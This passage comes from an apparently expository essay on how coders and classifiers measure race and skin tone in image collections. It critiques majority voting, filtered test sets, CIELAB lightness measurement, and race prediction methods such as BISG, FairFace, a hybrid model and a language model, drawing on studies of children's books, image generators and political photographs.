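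This is not an error in an audit of perceived race, as long as the coders resemble the viewers the audit is about. Feliciano's student coders came from a campus where about half the students were Asian and fewer than 2% were Black, so they may not see faces the way newspaper readers in Atlanta do.

If the target is self-identified race, no amount of agreement can replace asking people. For multiracial people, the photograph may simply not contain the answer. Meyers, Gaither and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting biracial identity strength*, found that observers could not tell from photographs how strongly people with Black and White backgrounds identified with their racial group. (The first of their three studies used only 33 photographs, too few to reliably detect anything but a fairly strong relationship.)

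Coders from the right population can serve as the standard for perceived race, but a high kappa alone does not qualify them as the standard for self-identified race.

### Majority votes

Most datasets reduce several coders' answers to one label by majority vote. This is sensible if there is a right answer and the coders make independent mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. It works badly for perceived race when viewers really see a face differently.

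Suppose a collection has 100 faces, each of which looks Latino to 40% of viewers. The average viewer will see 40 Latinos. With three coders per face, the probability of a majority for "Latino" is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

so the audit will report about 35 Latinos. With seven coders it will report about 29, and with a very large panel none at all. The more an auditor spends on coders, the further the result moves from what viewers see. Averaging the votes instead gives 40 on average, however many coders there are.

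Feliciano required 60% agreement to assign a label, which meant at least five of the seven coders. A dater with five votes for Latino and two for White got the same label as one with seven votes for Latino. Coders cast 14% of their votes for White on photographs of daters who were both Black and White, but only one of these 42 daters was labeled White.

### Test sets of easy faces

Researchers often discard the faces on which coders disagree, as Kärkkäinen and Joo did for FairFace. This may be worth doing for a training set, but removing those faces from a test set makes the classifier look more accurate than it is.

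Suppose coders agree on the race of 80% of the faces in a collection. A classifier matches self-reported race for 95% of those faces, but for only 60% of the faces the coders disagree on. Its accuracy is 88% on the whole collection, but 95% on a test set limited to faces the coders agree on.

The orthodontic study is an example of such selection. Its high agreement rates cover only the 1,521 patients for whom both observers chose a single race, which leaves out a fifth of the sample. When at least one observer chose more than one race, agreement was only 66%. Edgar and colleagues disclose this, but a reader who sees only the main figures will overestimate how well the observers agreed.

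Discarding disputed faces also removes more people from some groups than from others. Feliciano's 60% rule would remove about 1% of the Black daters, 11% of the Latino daters and 36% of the daters who were both Black and White. The test would therefore overstate a classifier's accuracy most on the groups that are hardest to label. It is better to keep the disputed faces and report the classifier's results on them separately.

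### Errors that coders and classifiers share

Adding more coders doesn't remove an error that all of them make. The student coders in Feliciano's study relied mainly on skin colour. Her model predicts that coders will label over 90% of self-identified Whites as White, but only 63% of those with medium skin.

A network trained to reproduce these labels perfectly would, on White people with medium skin, score 100% against the students' labels and about 63% against the daters' own answers. If new students from the same campus then checked the network, they would probably go by skin colour too and confirm most of its mistakes. The paper would report high agreement between humans and machine, and this check would look like independent support.

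To find such errors, researchers need reference labels that don't contain the same errors. Self-reports are best if the target is self-identified race, and even a few hundred would show which groups the coders misjudge. If the target is perceived race, labels from coders of another region or background can show how much the original labels depend on local habits.

### Correct labels that leave people out

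Coders can also confirm every label a system gives and still miss what is wrong with its output. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned about five descriptive labels per picture. Crowd workers checked 9,250 pictures that members of Congress had tweeted. Each picture came with five possible labels, some from Google and some drawn at random from other pictures, and the workers ticked those that applied. They mostly accepted Google's labels and rejected the random ones, so the service did well on this test.

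The workers also said whether they saw any men or women in each picture. Google's service detected men in 45% of the pictures where workers saw men, but detected women in only 26% of the pictures where workers saw women. It hardly ever reported a person the workers did not see. But because it missed women more often, a count based on it would make a collection with equal numbers of pictures of men and of women appear about 36% female.

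The choice of labels also differed by gender. In the members' official portraits, women received about three times as many labels for physical traits as men did, while men received more for occupation. The service labeled more than half of the women "hairstyle" and almost none of the men, though nearly all of the men had visible hair. Schwemmer and colleagues found no substantial differences of this kind by ethnicity. Google has since removed the gender labels, so the figures are of historical interest, but many audits still check labels the same way. Showing coders only the labels a system has produced can reveal false labels but not missing ones. To find the people a racial audit has missed, coders have to mark everyone they see in a random sample of pictures, preferably before they see the system's output.

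### What a validation report should contain

Researchers should first report how many coders they used, where the coders lived, how they described their own race and how many judged each face. Edgar and colleagues do this well. They report that seven of their eight observers were European American and the eighth was both African American and European American, and they warn that the group was not representative even of Albuquerque.

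A study should also say whether the coders saw the whole picture or a crop, whether they saw a caption or a name, exactly which categories they were given, and whether they could choose two races or decline to answer. Leaving this out makes the data hard to interpret for years afterward. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) reviewed papers based on a long-running American survey that has four measures of race, and often could not tell which one a paper had used. The default measure combined interviewers' observations with surnames, language and other clues, and it counted Filipinos as Hispanic. Many researchers had also relabeled its "non-Black, non-Hispanic" category as "White".

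Studies should report agreement for each group, because an overall figure mostly reflects the largest groups. The interviewers in the 2000 survey matched the census answers 95% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time for other races. Studies should also say whether they group people by the coders' label or by the people's own, since the two can give quite different rates. Publishing the full confusion matrix lets readers calculate both. Studies should publish the individual votes too, so that others can average them instead of relying on the majority.

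Finally, readers need to know how the researchers chose the validation sample and which faces they dropped. In a collection that is 2% Southeast Asian, a random sample of 1,000 faces will contain about 20 Southeast Asians. If the classifier gets half of them right, the margin of error on that figure is about 22 percentage points. Researchers can sample more faces from small groups, much as Schwemmer and colleagues did with rare labels and with pictures from underrepresented groups of politicians. But the raw accuracy then no longer describes the collection, so they have to weight each face by the inverse of its chance of selection.

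## Is skin tone a sounder measure than race?

Skin tone avoids some of the trouble coders have with race. It varies continuously, so an auditor can measure it without deciding where "White" ends and "Middle Eastern" begins. *What We Teach About Race and Gender* (Adukia, Eble and colleagues, 2021), a study of American children's books, argues that software can measure skin colour more accurately than race. Software reads the colour of every pixel directly, whereas a racial label depends on the observer and the culture.

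Skin tone also matters independently of race. Monk (2021) criticises the American habit of treating "race" and "colour" as synonyms. An article on the economics site VoxDev reports that the Latin Americans with the darkest skin earn 20% less than those with the lightest and have two fewer years of schooling, after adjusting for gender, mother's education and place of residence. These gaps persist within racial categories, so an audit that counted only race would miss them. The 20% figure may be somewhat too high, because interviewers judged skin tone by eye and may have seen richer people as lighter.

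### Rating skin tone by eye

The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, from I (pale white) to VI (dark brown or black). Dermatologists devised it to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Photographs don't show this reaction, so people who apply the scale to images go by colour alone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) notes that the scale was based on mostly white populations and represents darker skin poorly. The newer Monk Skin Tone scale has ten shades and represents darker skin better. Surveys in Latin America often use the PERLA palette, which has 11 colours. With a palette, the rater picks the shade that looks closest to the person's skin.

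The numbers on these scales are only ranks. Going from Monk 2 to Monk 3 may be a smaller change in colour than going from 7 to 8, so an average Monk score is harder to interpret than it looks.

Raters' judgments of skin tone also depend on more than colour. In *Colored Perceptions*, Garcia and Abascal (2016) tested whether a name changes the skin tone people see. They showed 560 American adults ten faces that other people had been about equally likely to call White or Hispanic. Each face had a randomly chosen Hispanic or non-Hispanic name, such as Margarita or Margaret. Participants chose the closest match from an 11-tone palette directly below the picture. On average, they rated the same faces 0.26 of a tone darker with a Hispanic name. The difference was 0.37 for men's faces and 0.16 for women's.

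Garcia and Abascal describe this as about one person in four choosing a shade one step darker, though 13% choosing two steps darker would give the same average. The shift is small, but it appeared even though a name is a faint cue and the palette was right beside the face. They could not tell whether people were reacting to ethnicity or to class, because in their pretest every distinctively Hispanic name suggested a lower class than the non-Hispanic names did. The distinction hardly matters for an auditor, because in either case coders who see captions will probably rate people with Hispanic names as slightly darker, and the audit will then find a link between names and skin tone that the coders partly created.

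The rater's own race also affects skin tone ratings. Garcia and Abascal cite earlier research in which White interviewers rated Black respondents' skin darker than Black interviewers did.

### From pixels to lightness

Software usually expresses skin colour in CIELAB, a colour system in which equal numerical distances between colours look roughly equal to the eye. Its three coordinates are L*, which is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white); a*, which runs from green to red; and b*, which runs from blue to yellow.

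Adukia and colleagues first use a neural network to mark which pixels of a face are skin, leaving out the eyes and mouth. They then sort the skin pixels into five clusters of similar colour and drop the two smallest, which tend to be shadows, highlights or stray pixels that aren't skin. Finally, they convert the average colour of each remaining cluster to CIELAB and combine the three, giving larger clusters more weight.

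Suppose one of these colours has red, green and blue values of 200, 150 and 120 out of 255, which is a light brown. Image files store brightness on a curve, so the program first undoes the curve, leaving 58% of the maximum red light, 30% of the green and 19% of the blue. It then adds these up, weighted by how strongly each contributes to perceived brightness (about 0.21, 0.72 and 0.07). The result is a luminance of 0.35, where white is 1. The lightness is

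L* = 116 × ∛0.35 − 16 ≈ 66

Similar formulas give an a* of 15 and a b* of 23, so the colour is a little red and rather more yellow. The ratio of b* to a* determines the hue, which is an angle of 57 degrees on a scale where 0 is red and 90 is yellow. The program matches the colour to the nearest of the ten Monk scale shades in CIELAB.

If half as much light had reached the camera at the same exposure, the luminance would be about 0.18 and L* would be 49, a drop of 17 points with no change in hue or in the person's skin. Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, applied nearly the same method to photographs of 505 players in the Women's National Basketball Association, using official portraits where they could. The average L* was 45 for Black players and 64 for the others. Poor lighting can therefore change a face's measured lightness by almost as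 much as the average difference between the two groups.

### Do people and software see the same tone?

Rejón (2025), in *Automated transcoloration?*, compared an algorithm with human raters on 3,000 official portraits of Mexican legislators, all with a white background and similar light. The algorithm matched the colour of each face to a PERLA shade. Between three and seven people, recruited through social media by an anti-racist organisation, did the same by eye. The algorithm's shade matched the rounded human average for only 5.2% of the portraits. The two methods' rankings of the legislators from light to dark had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

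Earlier research had found that hair, lips and gender affect the skin tone people perceive, and Rejón attributes the disagreement to features like these. That is plausible, but the study did not test them separately, and differences between screens, careless raters or mistakes by the algorithm would also lower agreement. The small number of exact matches may mean that one method gave consistently lighter results than the other, which lips and hair would not easily explain. A better test is to compare people whose skin gave the same machine reading, as *Gender, Socioeconomic Status, and Perceptions of Skin Color* (2026) does with a survey of about 7,000 Mexicans whose skin was measured with a colorimeter.

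Rejón nevertheless concludes that the algorithm is a valid substitute for human raters, mainly because measures that give credit for near misses were high. One of these, Kendall's W, was 0.75. But with two sets of ratings, W equals (1 + r) / 2, where r is the rank correlation. The 0.75 is the correlation of 0.49 on another scale, and two unrelated sets of ratings would score 0.5. Cohen's kappa with credit for near misses was only 0.25. The algorithm may be good enough to show that one large group of politicians is darker than another, provided the photographs are alike, but it is a poor guide to how people see the skin tone in a single portrait.

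### A century of children's books

Adukia and colleagues measured race and skin tone in 1,130 award-winning books. Their "Mainstream" collection consists of books honoured by the Newbery and Caldecott awards, the oldest American prizes for children's books. Their "Diversity" collection consists of books honoured by awards that highlight particular groups, such as the Coretta Scott King award for African American writers.

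Most of the faces were drawings, which detectors trained on photographs often miss, so the researchers trained their own detector on 5,403 illustrated faces. About 93% of its detections were faces, but it missed nearly a quarter of the faces in the test. It found more than 54,000 faces in the books, and the software could isolate the skin in 81% of them. If the test was representative, only about six in ten of the faces in the books had their skin tone measured.

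The race classifier was trained on a public set of about 20,000 photographs. About 91% of its labels for race, gender and age were correct on photographs outside its training data. That is weak evidence of its accuracy on the books, because 84% of the faces detected in them were drawings.

The classifier labelled the great majority of the characters White, but the books look more varied by skin tone. When Adukia and colleagues divided the faces into light, medium and dark, almost half the faces in each collection were medium. About a third of the Mainstream faces were light, and about 40% of the Diversity faces were dark. Medium and dark faces also became more common over time.

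Among characters with the same racial label, those in Mainstream books were lighter, which a count of races could not have shown. Equal error rates can distort such comparisons when the collections differ in racial composition, although Adukia and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors would be the same in both collections and so would not. Suppose illustrators always give White characters an L* of 70 and everyone else 50, and the classifier labels all the White characters correctly but also labels a fifth of the others White. The faces labelled White will average 69.6 in a collection that is 90% White and 66.7 in one that is 50% White, although the illustrators drew White characters identically in both. The finding about Mainstream books may still be true, but hand-labelled drawings would be needed to rule out this distortion.

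The same problem affects the finding that children had lighter skin than adults in every collection. Adukia and colleagues acknowledge that the software might be more likely to classify a light-skinned face as a child's.

Drawn faces can also have colours that no person has. The researchers separated out grey, blue and green faces, and treated a colour as human only if its red value was at least as high as its green, and its green at least as high as its blue. They warn that illustrators sometimes use browns that break this rule, so the method may undercount dark-skinned characters.

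### Lighting, cameras and generated images

Photographs of the same person show how much error lighting and cameras can cause. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer, 2026) applied the children's-book method to official photographs of Brazilian election candidates, some of whom had run several times. When half of a person's photographs were used to correct for errors in the other half, the estimated effect of skin tone on wages more than doubled. Random error weakens a relationship in proportion to the share of noise in the measure, so more than half of the variation in tone behind the original estimate was probably noise. Web images are likely to contain more error than these standardised portraits.

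Random errors mostly cancel out in the average tone of a large collection, but they make the range of tones look wider than it is. Errors that depend on what the picture shows don't cancel out. For example, if a collection shows Black people mainly as musicians on dim stages, their skin will measure darker than it would in daylight.

Balestrio tried to correct for lighting in an audit of two image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The audit used 3,200 images made from four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". Before measuring the skin, the software evened out the contrast and then adjusted the colours as if the brightest part of the background were white. According to Balestrio, warm lighting otherwise makes faces measure too dark and hides how light most of them are. But if the brightest part of the background is a cream wall, the correction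 will make the face too blue.

The racial labels came from DeepFace. The table averages the results over the four prompts.

| | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled White | 97% | 96% |
| Labelled women | 29% | 94% |
| Fitzpatrick type I or II | 92% | 55% |
| Mean Monk score (10 is darkest) | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The two generators look almost the same by race but clearly differ by skin tone. An audit that reported only race would have missed this difference, though make-up may explain some of it. Balestrio noticed that the generated women often wore blush or other warm-toned make-up, and Gemini produced far more women. Faces are matched to shades by redness as well as lightness, so blush can move a face to a darker category. This explanation is based on looking through the images, and Balestrio did not measure how much of the gap it accounts for. Comparing only the women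 from each generator would be a simple first check.

Correcting for make-up would not necessarily make the measurement more accurate. A generated face has no skin underneath the make-up, so an auditor can measure only the tone that viewers see.

### When tone can answer an audit question

Skin tone is the right measure when an auditor wants to know about skin itself, such as whether dark-skinned people are rare in a collection, or whether the Black women in its advertisements have lighter skin than those in its news photographs. Tone is also useful for testing software. Balestrio recalls that in *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found commercial programs that misclassified the gender of more than 30% of darker-skinned women but made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

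Comparing skin tones requires images with similar lighting and processing, or a difference between cameras will look like a difference between people. The census does not record skin tone, so it is also hard to say whether a collection has too few dark-skinned people relative to the population. Adukia and colleagues could compare racial shares with census figures, but they compared tones only within and between their collections.

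Skin tone cannot substitute for race, even in a fairly easy case with only two groups. The lightness (L*) values of the Black basketball players ranged from 21 to 71, and those of the other players from 42 to 79. If both groups roughly follow a bell curve, a dividing line at 56 would put about one player in seven on the wrong side. FairFace's labels differed from those of human raters for only 5% of the people in that study. With more groups, lightness is even less informative. If every Black person in a collection were replaced with an equally dark South Asian person, the distribution of lightness would not change.

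People also differ in how they translate skin tone into race. In the Brazilian study, employers were 10 percentage points more likely to record university graduates as White than workers of the same skin tone who had not finished high school. Employers in the North were much more likely than those in the South to record workers of a given tone as non-White. An auditor who converts skin tones into racial shares has to choose one of these conventions, and so ends up with the same disputed categories as an auditor who classifies race directly.

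## What have political scientists found when they coded race from photographs?

Political scientists who study whether a senator poses with Black voters, or whether a city council's racial makeup matches its city's, have to assign people to racial categories and accept some errors. They cannot use skin tone instead, because both questions are about racial groups. When they study officials, they can look up each person's race and measure the errors.

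### Members of Congress on Facebook

Anastasopoulos and colleagues started from the idea that politicians choose whom they pose with for effect. To test it, they showed each of 1,072 Americans one of seven pictures of Lou Barletta, a little-known Republican congressman. When Barletta stood next to Black people, 62% of viewers guessed that he was a Democrat, compared with 36 to 44% for the other pictures.

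The roughly 192,000 Facebook photographs came from 230 representatives and 52 senators, but the researchers classified only a random tenth of the photographs that contained faces. That is at most 68 photographs per member on average.

Their classifier was a network that already recognised everyday objects. They trained it further on 17,500 pictures of celebrities and 44,000 high school yearbook portraits, all in black and white, to classify people as White, African-American, Asian or Hispanic. It did worse on the Facebook pictures. People in yearbooks face the camera in even light, while people on Facebook may be squinting or wearing a cap, and a network can learn cues that work only in its training pictures. Computer vision researchers call this problem domain shift.

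To address this, the researchers took Facebook faces that the network had labelled with high confidence, checked the labels by hand, and retrained the network with these faces added to the training set. This helped, but the added faces were ones the network could already classify with confidence, and probably didn't include harder ones like the man squinting under his cap. The final accuracy was 90% for White, 85% for African-American, 75% for Asian and 65% for Hispanic faces in cross-validation, which means testing the network on parts of the labelled data that it did not train on. Most of those data were yearbook portraits and celebrities, so accuracy on ordinary Facebook faces was probably lower. A random sample of Facebook faces labelled by human coders would have been a better test.

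White Democrats in both chambers posted pictures with a larger share of Black and Asian people than White Republicans did, and with about the same share of Hispanics. In the House, the Black share in Democrats' pictures rose with the Black share of their districts, but Republicans' pictures showed no such relationship. Anastasopoulos and colleagues interpret this as electoral strategy, since Democrats depend more on minority voters, though they acknowledge that the matching may be unintentional.

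### Could classifier errors explain the party difference?

Errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the parties in Black faces. If the network makes the same mistakes on both parties' pictures, the measured gap will usually be smaller than the real one. Mistakes could create a gap where none exists only if they differed by party, for example because the parties pose in different places. *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images*, a follow-up that Anastasopoulos wrote with a different team, provides a rough check on this. In that study, Google's image-labelling service found trees in 11% of Democrats' pictures and 9% of Republicans'. Even if the network's error rate were 20 percentage points higher on pictures with trees, this would make the parties' overall error rates differ by only about half a point.

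The result for Hispanics is much weaker. Suppose Democrats' pictures are 11% Hispanic and 70% White, while Republicans' are 6% Hispanic and 85% White. A network that correctly labels 65% of Hispanics and mislabels 5% of White people as Hispanic would classify 10.7% of Democrats' pictures and 8.2% of Republicans' as Hispanic. The measured gap would be 2.5 percentage points instead of 5, which would be easy to miss with a few dozen pictures per member.

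Errors may also explain part of the difference between the parties in how closely the pictures matched the districts. One analysis compared members within the same state, using the racial mix of their pictures to predict the racial mix of their districts. Random error in a predictor flattens the estimated relationship, especially when the true values vary little. Republicans' pictures contained fewer Black people, so the Black share probably varied less among Republicans, and the same amount of error would flatten any relationship more for them.

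The follow-up study used a different network and training set. It covered 68 White male politicians from each party and excluded their own faces, so the figures describe only the people who appeared with them.

| Label | Democrats' pictures | Republicans' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| White | 71.2% | 82.9% |
| Black | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Asian | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Indian | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Other | 2.6% | 1.6% |

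The gap in Black faces appears again, so a quirk of the first network is unlikely to explain it. The "Indian" figures can't be right, since people of Indian descent make up less than 2% of the US population. The classifier had no Hispanic category, and the researchers noticed that it sometimes labelled Hispanic faces "Indian". The labels don't show how many faces in the "Indian" and "Other" rows are Hispanic, but if many are, Democrats did pose with more Hispanics, contrary to the 2016 result.

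The follow-up study reports that all of these party differences are statistically significant, but its tests treat every face as an independent observation. The same aides and local officials appear in many pictures, and the comparison is really between two groups of 68 politicians. The gap for Black faces is probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter test, but the gap for Asian faces, with a p-value of 0.03, may not be.

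### Predicting race from names and addresses

Most political scientists who predict race don't use images. *Measuring Descriptive Representation at Scale* (Lee and Velez 2025) reviewed more than 90 recent social science articles that predicted people's race. About 60% used surnames, alone or with place of residence, and 5% used images.

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which researchers also use to study lending and criminal justice, as Argyle and Barber (2024) note in *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records*. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial breakdown of people with each common surname, and of the residents of each area. BISG combines the two with Bayes' rule:

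P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | place) / P(race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results for all the races must be scaled to add up to 1. For example, a surname's bearers might be 20% Black and 80% White in a country with five White people for every Black person. The surname alone then gives odds of 1 to 4 that a bearer is Black. In a town with two Black residents for every White one, Black people are ten times as common relative to White people as they are nationally. The odds for a bearer who lives there are therefore 10 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to 71%.

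The formula assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to have a given surname wherever they live. When researchers apply it to politicians, they also assume that a town's politicians have the same racial makeup as its residents, though whether they do is often what the researchers want to find out.

Lee and Velez use Ferguson, Missouri, to illustrate the problem. About 67% of its residents are Black, but before 2014 the city had never elected a Black mayor, and only two Black people had ever served on its council. BISG labels 36% of the candidates in its local elections Black, but only 5% were. Someone relying on BISG would conclude that the Black share of candidates was about half the Black share of residents, when it was less than a tenth.

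### Six methods compared

Lee and Velez tested six methods on more than 16,000 mayors and city councillors who held office in over 800 American cities between 1950 and 2021. The first three were the surname alone, BISG, and fully Bayesian BISG, which adds first and middle names and allows for errors in the census. The fourth was a neural network that reads the sequence of letters in a full name. The fifth was FairFace. They reduced its seven groups to four by combining the three Asian groups and counting Middle Eastern people as White.

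The sixth was their own hybrid, which combines the probabilities from the surname with those from FairFace. They fit a multinomial logistic regression on 70% of the officials to estimate how much weight each probability should get for each group. For instance, the model can give more weight to a strongly Latino surname than to FairFace's classification of the face as White. The hybrid does not use the official's place of residence, so it avoids the Ferguson problem.

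The table shows the results for the other 30%, who were 73% White, 15% Black, 10% Latino and 3% Asian.

| Method | Overall error | Black officials missed | Latino officials missed | Asian officials missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 18.1% | 90% | 14% | 33% |
| BISG | 15.5% | 50% | 11% | 27% |
| Fully Bayesian BISG | 14.6% | 40% | 12% | 24% |
| Letter-sequence network | 22.9% | 98% | 53% | 49% |
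| Images only | 18.8% | 43% | 91% | 29% |
| Hybrid | 11.2% | 37% | 14% | 28% |

Labelling everyone White would have given an error of 27%, so the overall figures are less impressive than they look. The hybrid method does best because the surname and image methods mislabel different people. Many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among White Americans. For example, the surname method labels the Black politicians Hakeem Jeffries and Tim Scott as White, while FairFace labels both as Black.

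The image-based method failed almost completely to identify Latinos, labelling 83% of them White. Latinos were a tenth of the officials but accounted for nearly half the errors. Counting the image labels would have put the Latino share at about 1.5% instead of 10%. Lee and Velez suggest that the network relies on skin tone, which is a poor guide to whether someone is Latino because Latinos can have any skin colour.

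Lowering the probability threshold for labelling a face Latino would not have solved the problem. To find 91% of the Latino officials from images alone, Lee and Velez would have had to label 42% of everyone else Latino, compared with 5% using the hybrid. Discarding the uncertain cases would not have helped much either, because most of the methods often gave a high probability to the wrong group. Using images alone worked somewhat better, since the classifier's probabilities tended to be low when it wrongly labelled someone Black or Asian.

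### Whose faces were in the pictures?

The 18.8% is not FairFace's error rate on photographs of officials, because some of the pictures may have shown other people. Lee and Velez searched online for each official's first and last name and took the five most recent pictures that contained a face. They then averaged FairFace's probabilities, giving more weight to pictures that came earlier in the results. They deliberately did not check whether the pictures showed the official, partly to avoid working with identifiable photographs and partly because photographs of many local officials are hard to find. A search for someone who sat on a council in 1962 could easily return pictures of someone else with the same name.

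An official can therefore get the wrong label because the search found somebody else, or because FairFace misjudged the right person. The published figures do not separate these errors, but in Kärkkäinen and Joo's earlier tests on outside collections, FairFace mislabelled only 18.5% of Black faces. Here it missed 43% of Black officials, although averaging over five pictures should have reduced the errors. Many of the missed officials probably had White namesakes who came up in the search.

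For Latinos, the classifier itself is probably the main cause. In the same tests FairFace labelled only about a quarter of Latino faces correctly, and averaging makes this worse. If each of five pictures independently has a one in four chance of the label "Latino", the probability that at least three get it is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.10

This is close to the 9% of Latino officials whom Lee and Velez identified from images. The match is partly luck, because they averaged probabilities instead of counting votes, and five pictures of one person are not independent. But it shows that the search could have missed about 90% of Latinos even if it had always found the right person.

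Lee and Velez tested several ways in which the searches might have distorted their results, including the number of pictures available. When they collected up to 50 pictures per person, they found similar numbers for each group, from an average of 19 for Asian officials to 24 for White officials. Labels were more accurate for minority officials with fewer pictures and for White officials with more. Namesakes would explain this pattern. Searching for a common name brings up many other people, most of whom in the United States are White. Their pictures make the label more accurate if the official is White and less accurate otherwise.

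Pictures near the top of the search results gave correct labels slightly more often, probably because they were more likely to show the official. For names where the surname method was unsure, FairFace also tended to be unsure, spreading its probabilities more evenly over the groups, though its predictions were closer to the reference label. A search on a name returns people with that name, so the images contain some of the same information as the surname. They also contain some information from the first name, which the surname method ignores, so part of the hybrid's improvement may come from first names rather than faces.

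Finally, Lee and Velez tested whether racially mixed districts tend to elect people whose race is hard to judge from a picture, and found no evidence that they do. Such a pattern would make the image method's errors depend on the district, much as BISG's do. Running FairFace on a few hundred confirmed photographs of officials would check this more directly, and would also show how much of the 18.8% comes from the searches.

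### Does a larger Black population elect more Black officials?

Lee and Velez then used each method to answer a typical question in their field. They estimated how much more likely an official is to be Black in a city that is 42% Black than in one that is 1% Black, holding constant factors such as the state, the decade and the office. With the reference labels, the difference was 32 percentage points. The table compares this with the estimates from four of the methods. The fourth column shows the estimate to expect from each method's error rates if its errors were unrelated to the city. For example, the hybrid finds 63% of Black officials and wrongly labels 2.5% of the others Black, so it should preserve about 60% of the true difference, or 19 points.

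| Method | Black officials found | Others labelled Black | Expected difference | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 10% | 0.8% | 3 points | 2 points |
| BISG | 50% | 4.3% | 14 points | 48 points |
| Fully Bayesian BISG | 60% | 4.6% | 18 points | 38 points |
| Hybrid | 63% | 2.5% | 19 points | 22 points |

The surname method and the hybrid gave estimates close to what their error rates predict, so their errors seem to be largely unrelated to the city's population. Both versions of BISG gave estimates far above the expected figure. They label more people Black in cities with more Black residents, regardless of who holds office there, so part of the relationship in the data comes from the method itself.

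Lee and Velez conclude that the hybrid comes closest to the reference results in virtually all cases. That is true for Latinos, where the reference difference was 13 points and the hybrid's was less than one point higher. The two versions of BISG gave 17 and 18. For Black officials, however, the hybrid was 10 points too low, while fully Bayesian BISG was only 6 points too high. The hybrid's error is still preferable because it misses Black officials at a fairly steady rate, which a researcher can measure on a validation sample and correct. Fully Bayesian BISG also misses many Black officials, but its use of the city's population raises the estimate by more than the misses lower it. The net effect could be quite different in another set of cities.

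The hybrid also came closest to the true trend over time. According to the reference labels, the Black share of officials has risen since the 1950s, and every other method understated the rise. This is a little surprising because the hybrid used recent pictures to classify people who had held office decades ago.

### Where the reference labels came from

Lee and Velez took each official's race from non-profit organisations' lists, city websites, news articles and data from earlier studies. When these sources didn't give an official's race, they paid crowd workers about $0.30 per official to supply it. The workers had a 4% error rate in a check of 100 random names, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Some of the hybrid's 11.2% error therefore probably comes from mistakes in the reference labels.

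These labels also mix perceived race with self-identified race. Lee and Velez say they rely heavily on perceived race, but a politician's entry on a non-profit's list may well reflect how that person identifies. The two can differ even for famous people. Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina, gave her race as White when she registered to vote in 2001, although she publicly identifies as Indian American. BISG predicts the race people report on the census, so some of its apparent errors here may be cases where the official and the coder would have disagreed.

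If the crowd workers knew the officials' names, they may have used them. A worker who has to classify a light-skinned man called Hernández will probably choose Latino. The surname method will then be right because it also uses the name, and FairFace, which doesn't, will be wrong. This could explain some of the gap between missing 14% of Latinos and missing 91%, but not all of it.

A larger dataset from a team that includes both Lee and Velez shows how easily predictions can become reference labels. *American local government elections database* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides the race of most of about 78,000 candidates for local office. The team had collected labels for only 18% of the records that contained any racial information. They predicted the rest with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, using voter files, name-based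 probabilities and predictions from photographs. In a test on labelled candidates, the model found 80% of the Black and 87% of the Latino candidates. The figure for Black candidates is much better than the hybrid's 63% for Black officials, perhaps because of the voter files.

The accuracy may be lower for the other 82%, because candidates on a non-profit organisation's list are probably better known, with more pictures online and more complete records. The database labels which variables are estimates, but a researcher who overlooks the labels could use its race column to test a new face classifier, and would then be comparing the new classifier partly with an old one.

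### Are the photographs needed?

A language model given only names and cities can now do slightly better than the hybrid. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to classify the race of 1,000 officials from Lee and Velez's test set. Gemini classified 90.4% of them correctly, compared with 88.8% for the hybrid. Two other models came within half a percentage point of the hybrid.

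Without the city, Gemini's accuracy fell to 81.4%. Among Florida voters, leaving out the county had lowered accuracy by only one point, so the city must have given the model information that mattered more for officials. It may have helped the model identify the person. Local officials appear on campaign sites and in the news, and a model trained on text about a particular councillor in Toledo may have memorized that councillor's race. Dasanaike acknowledges this concern but points out that Gemini's lead over BISG was smaller for officials than for voters, whereas memorization should have made it larger. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the voter samples contained equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, while about 65% of the officials were White. BISG is already good at labelling White people, which left Gemini less room to improve on it.

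Another possibility is that the model's guesses depend partly on which cities have large Black populations. It would then repeat BISG's mistake in Ferguson, and a high overall accuracy would not reveal it. BISG tends to label Black voters White if they live in richer neighbourhoods. Dasanaike found that the language model nearly halved this tendency in three southern states, but it made no improvement for Hispanic voters. Repeating Lee and Velez's city comparison with Gemini's labels would show whether the problem also affects officials.

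Auditors of web images can use names only where a caption identifies the person. In those cases, surnames would help most with Latinos, the group that face classifiers classify worst. But the people named in captions are often politicians, athletes and actors, and a model that learns from them how to weigh names against faces may not work as well on the strangers in the other pictures.

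## How do wrong and missing labels change the measured composition?

Lee and Velez's hybrid correctly identifies 63% of Black officials and wrongly labels 2.5% of the others Black. With these two rates, a researcher can calculate the Black share the hybrid will report for a given true share. As long as the rates stay the same, the researcher can also calculate the true share from the reported one. The same arithmetic applies to faces in a web collection, although the rates there are harder to determine.

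### The composition formula

A classifier's count of a group consists of the members it finds and the outsiders it adds by mistake. As shares of everyone in the collection:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

In an example with invented figures, a classifier labels 65% of Latinos and 4% of everyone else as Latino. An auditor runs it on a news archive that is 5% Latino and a travel site that is 20% Latino.

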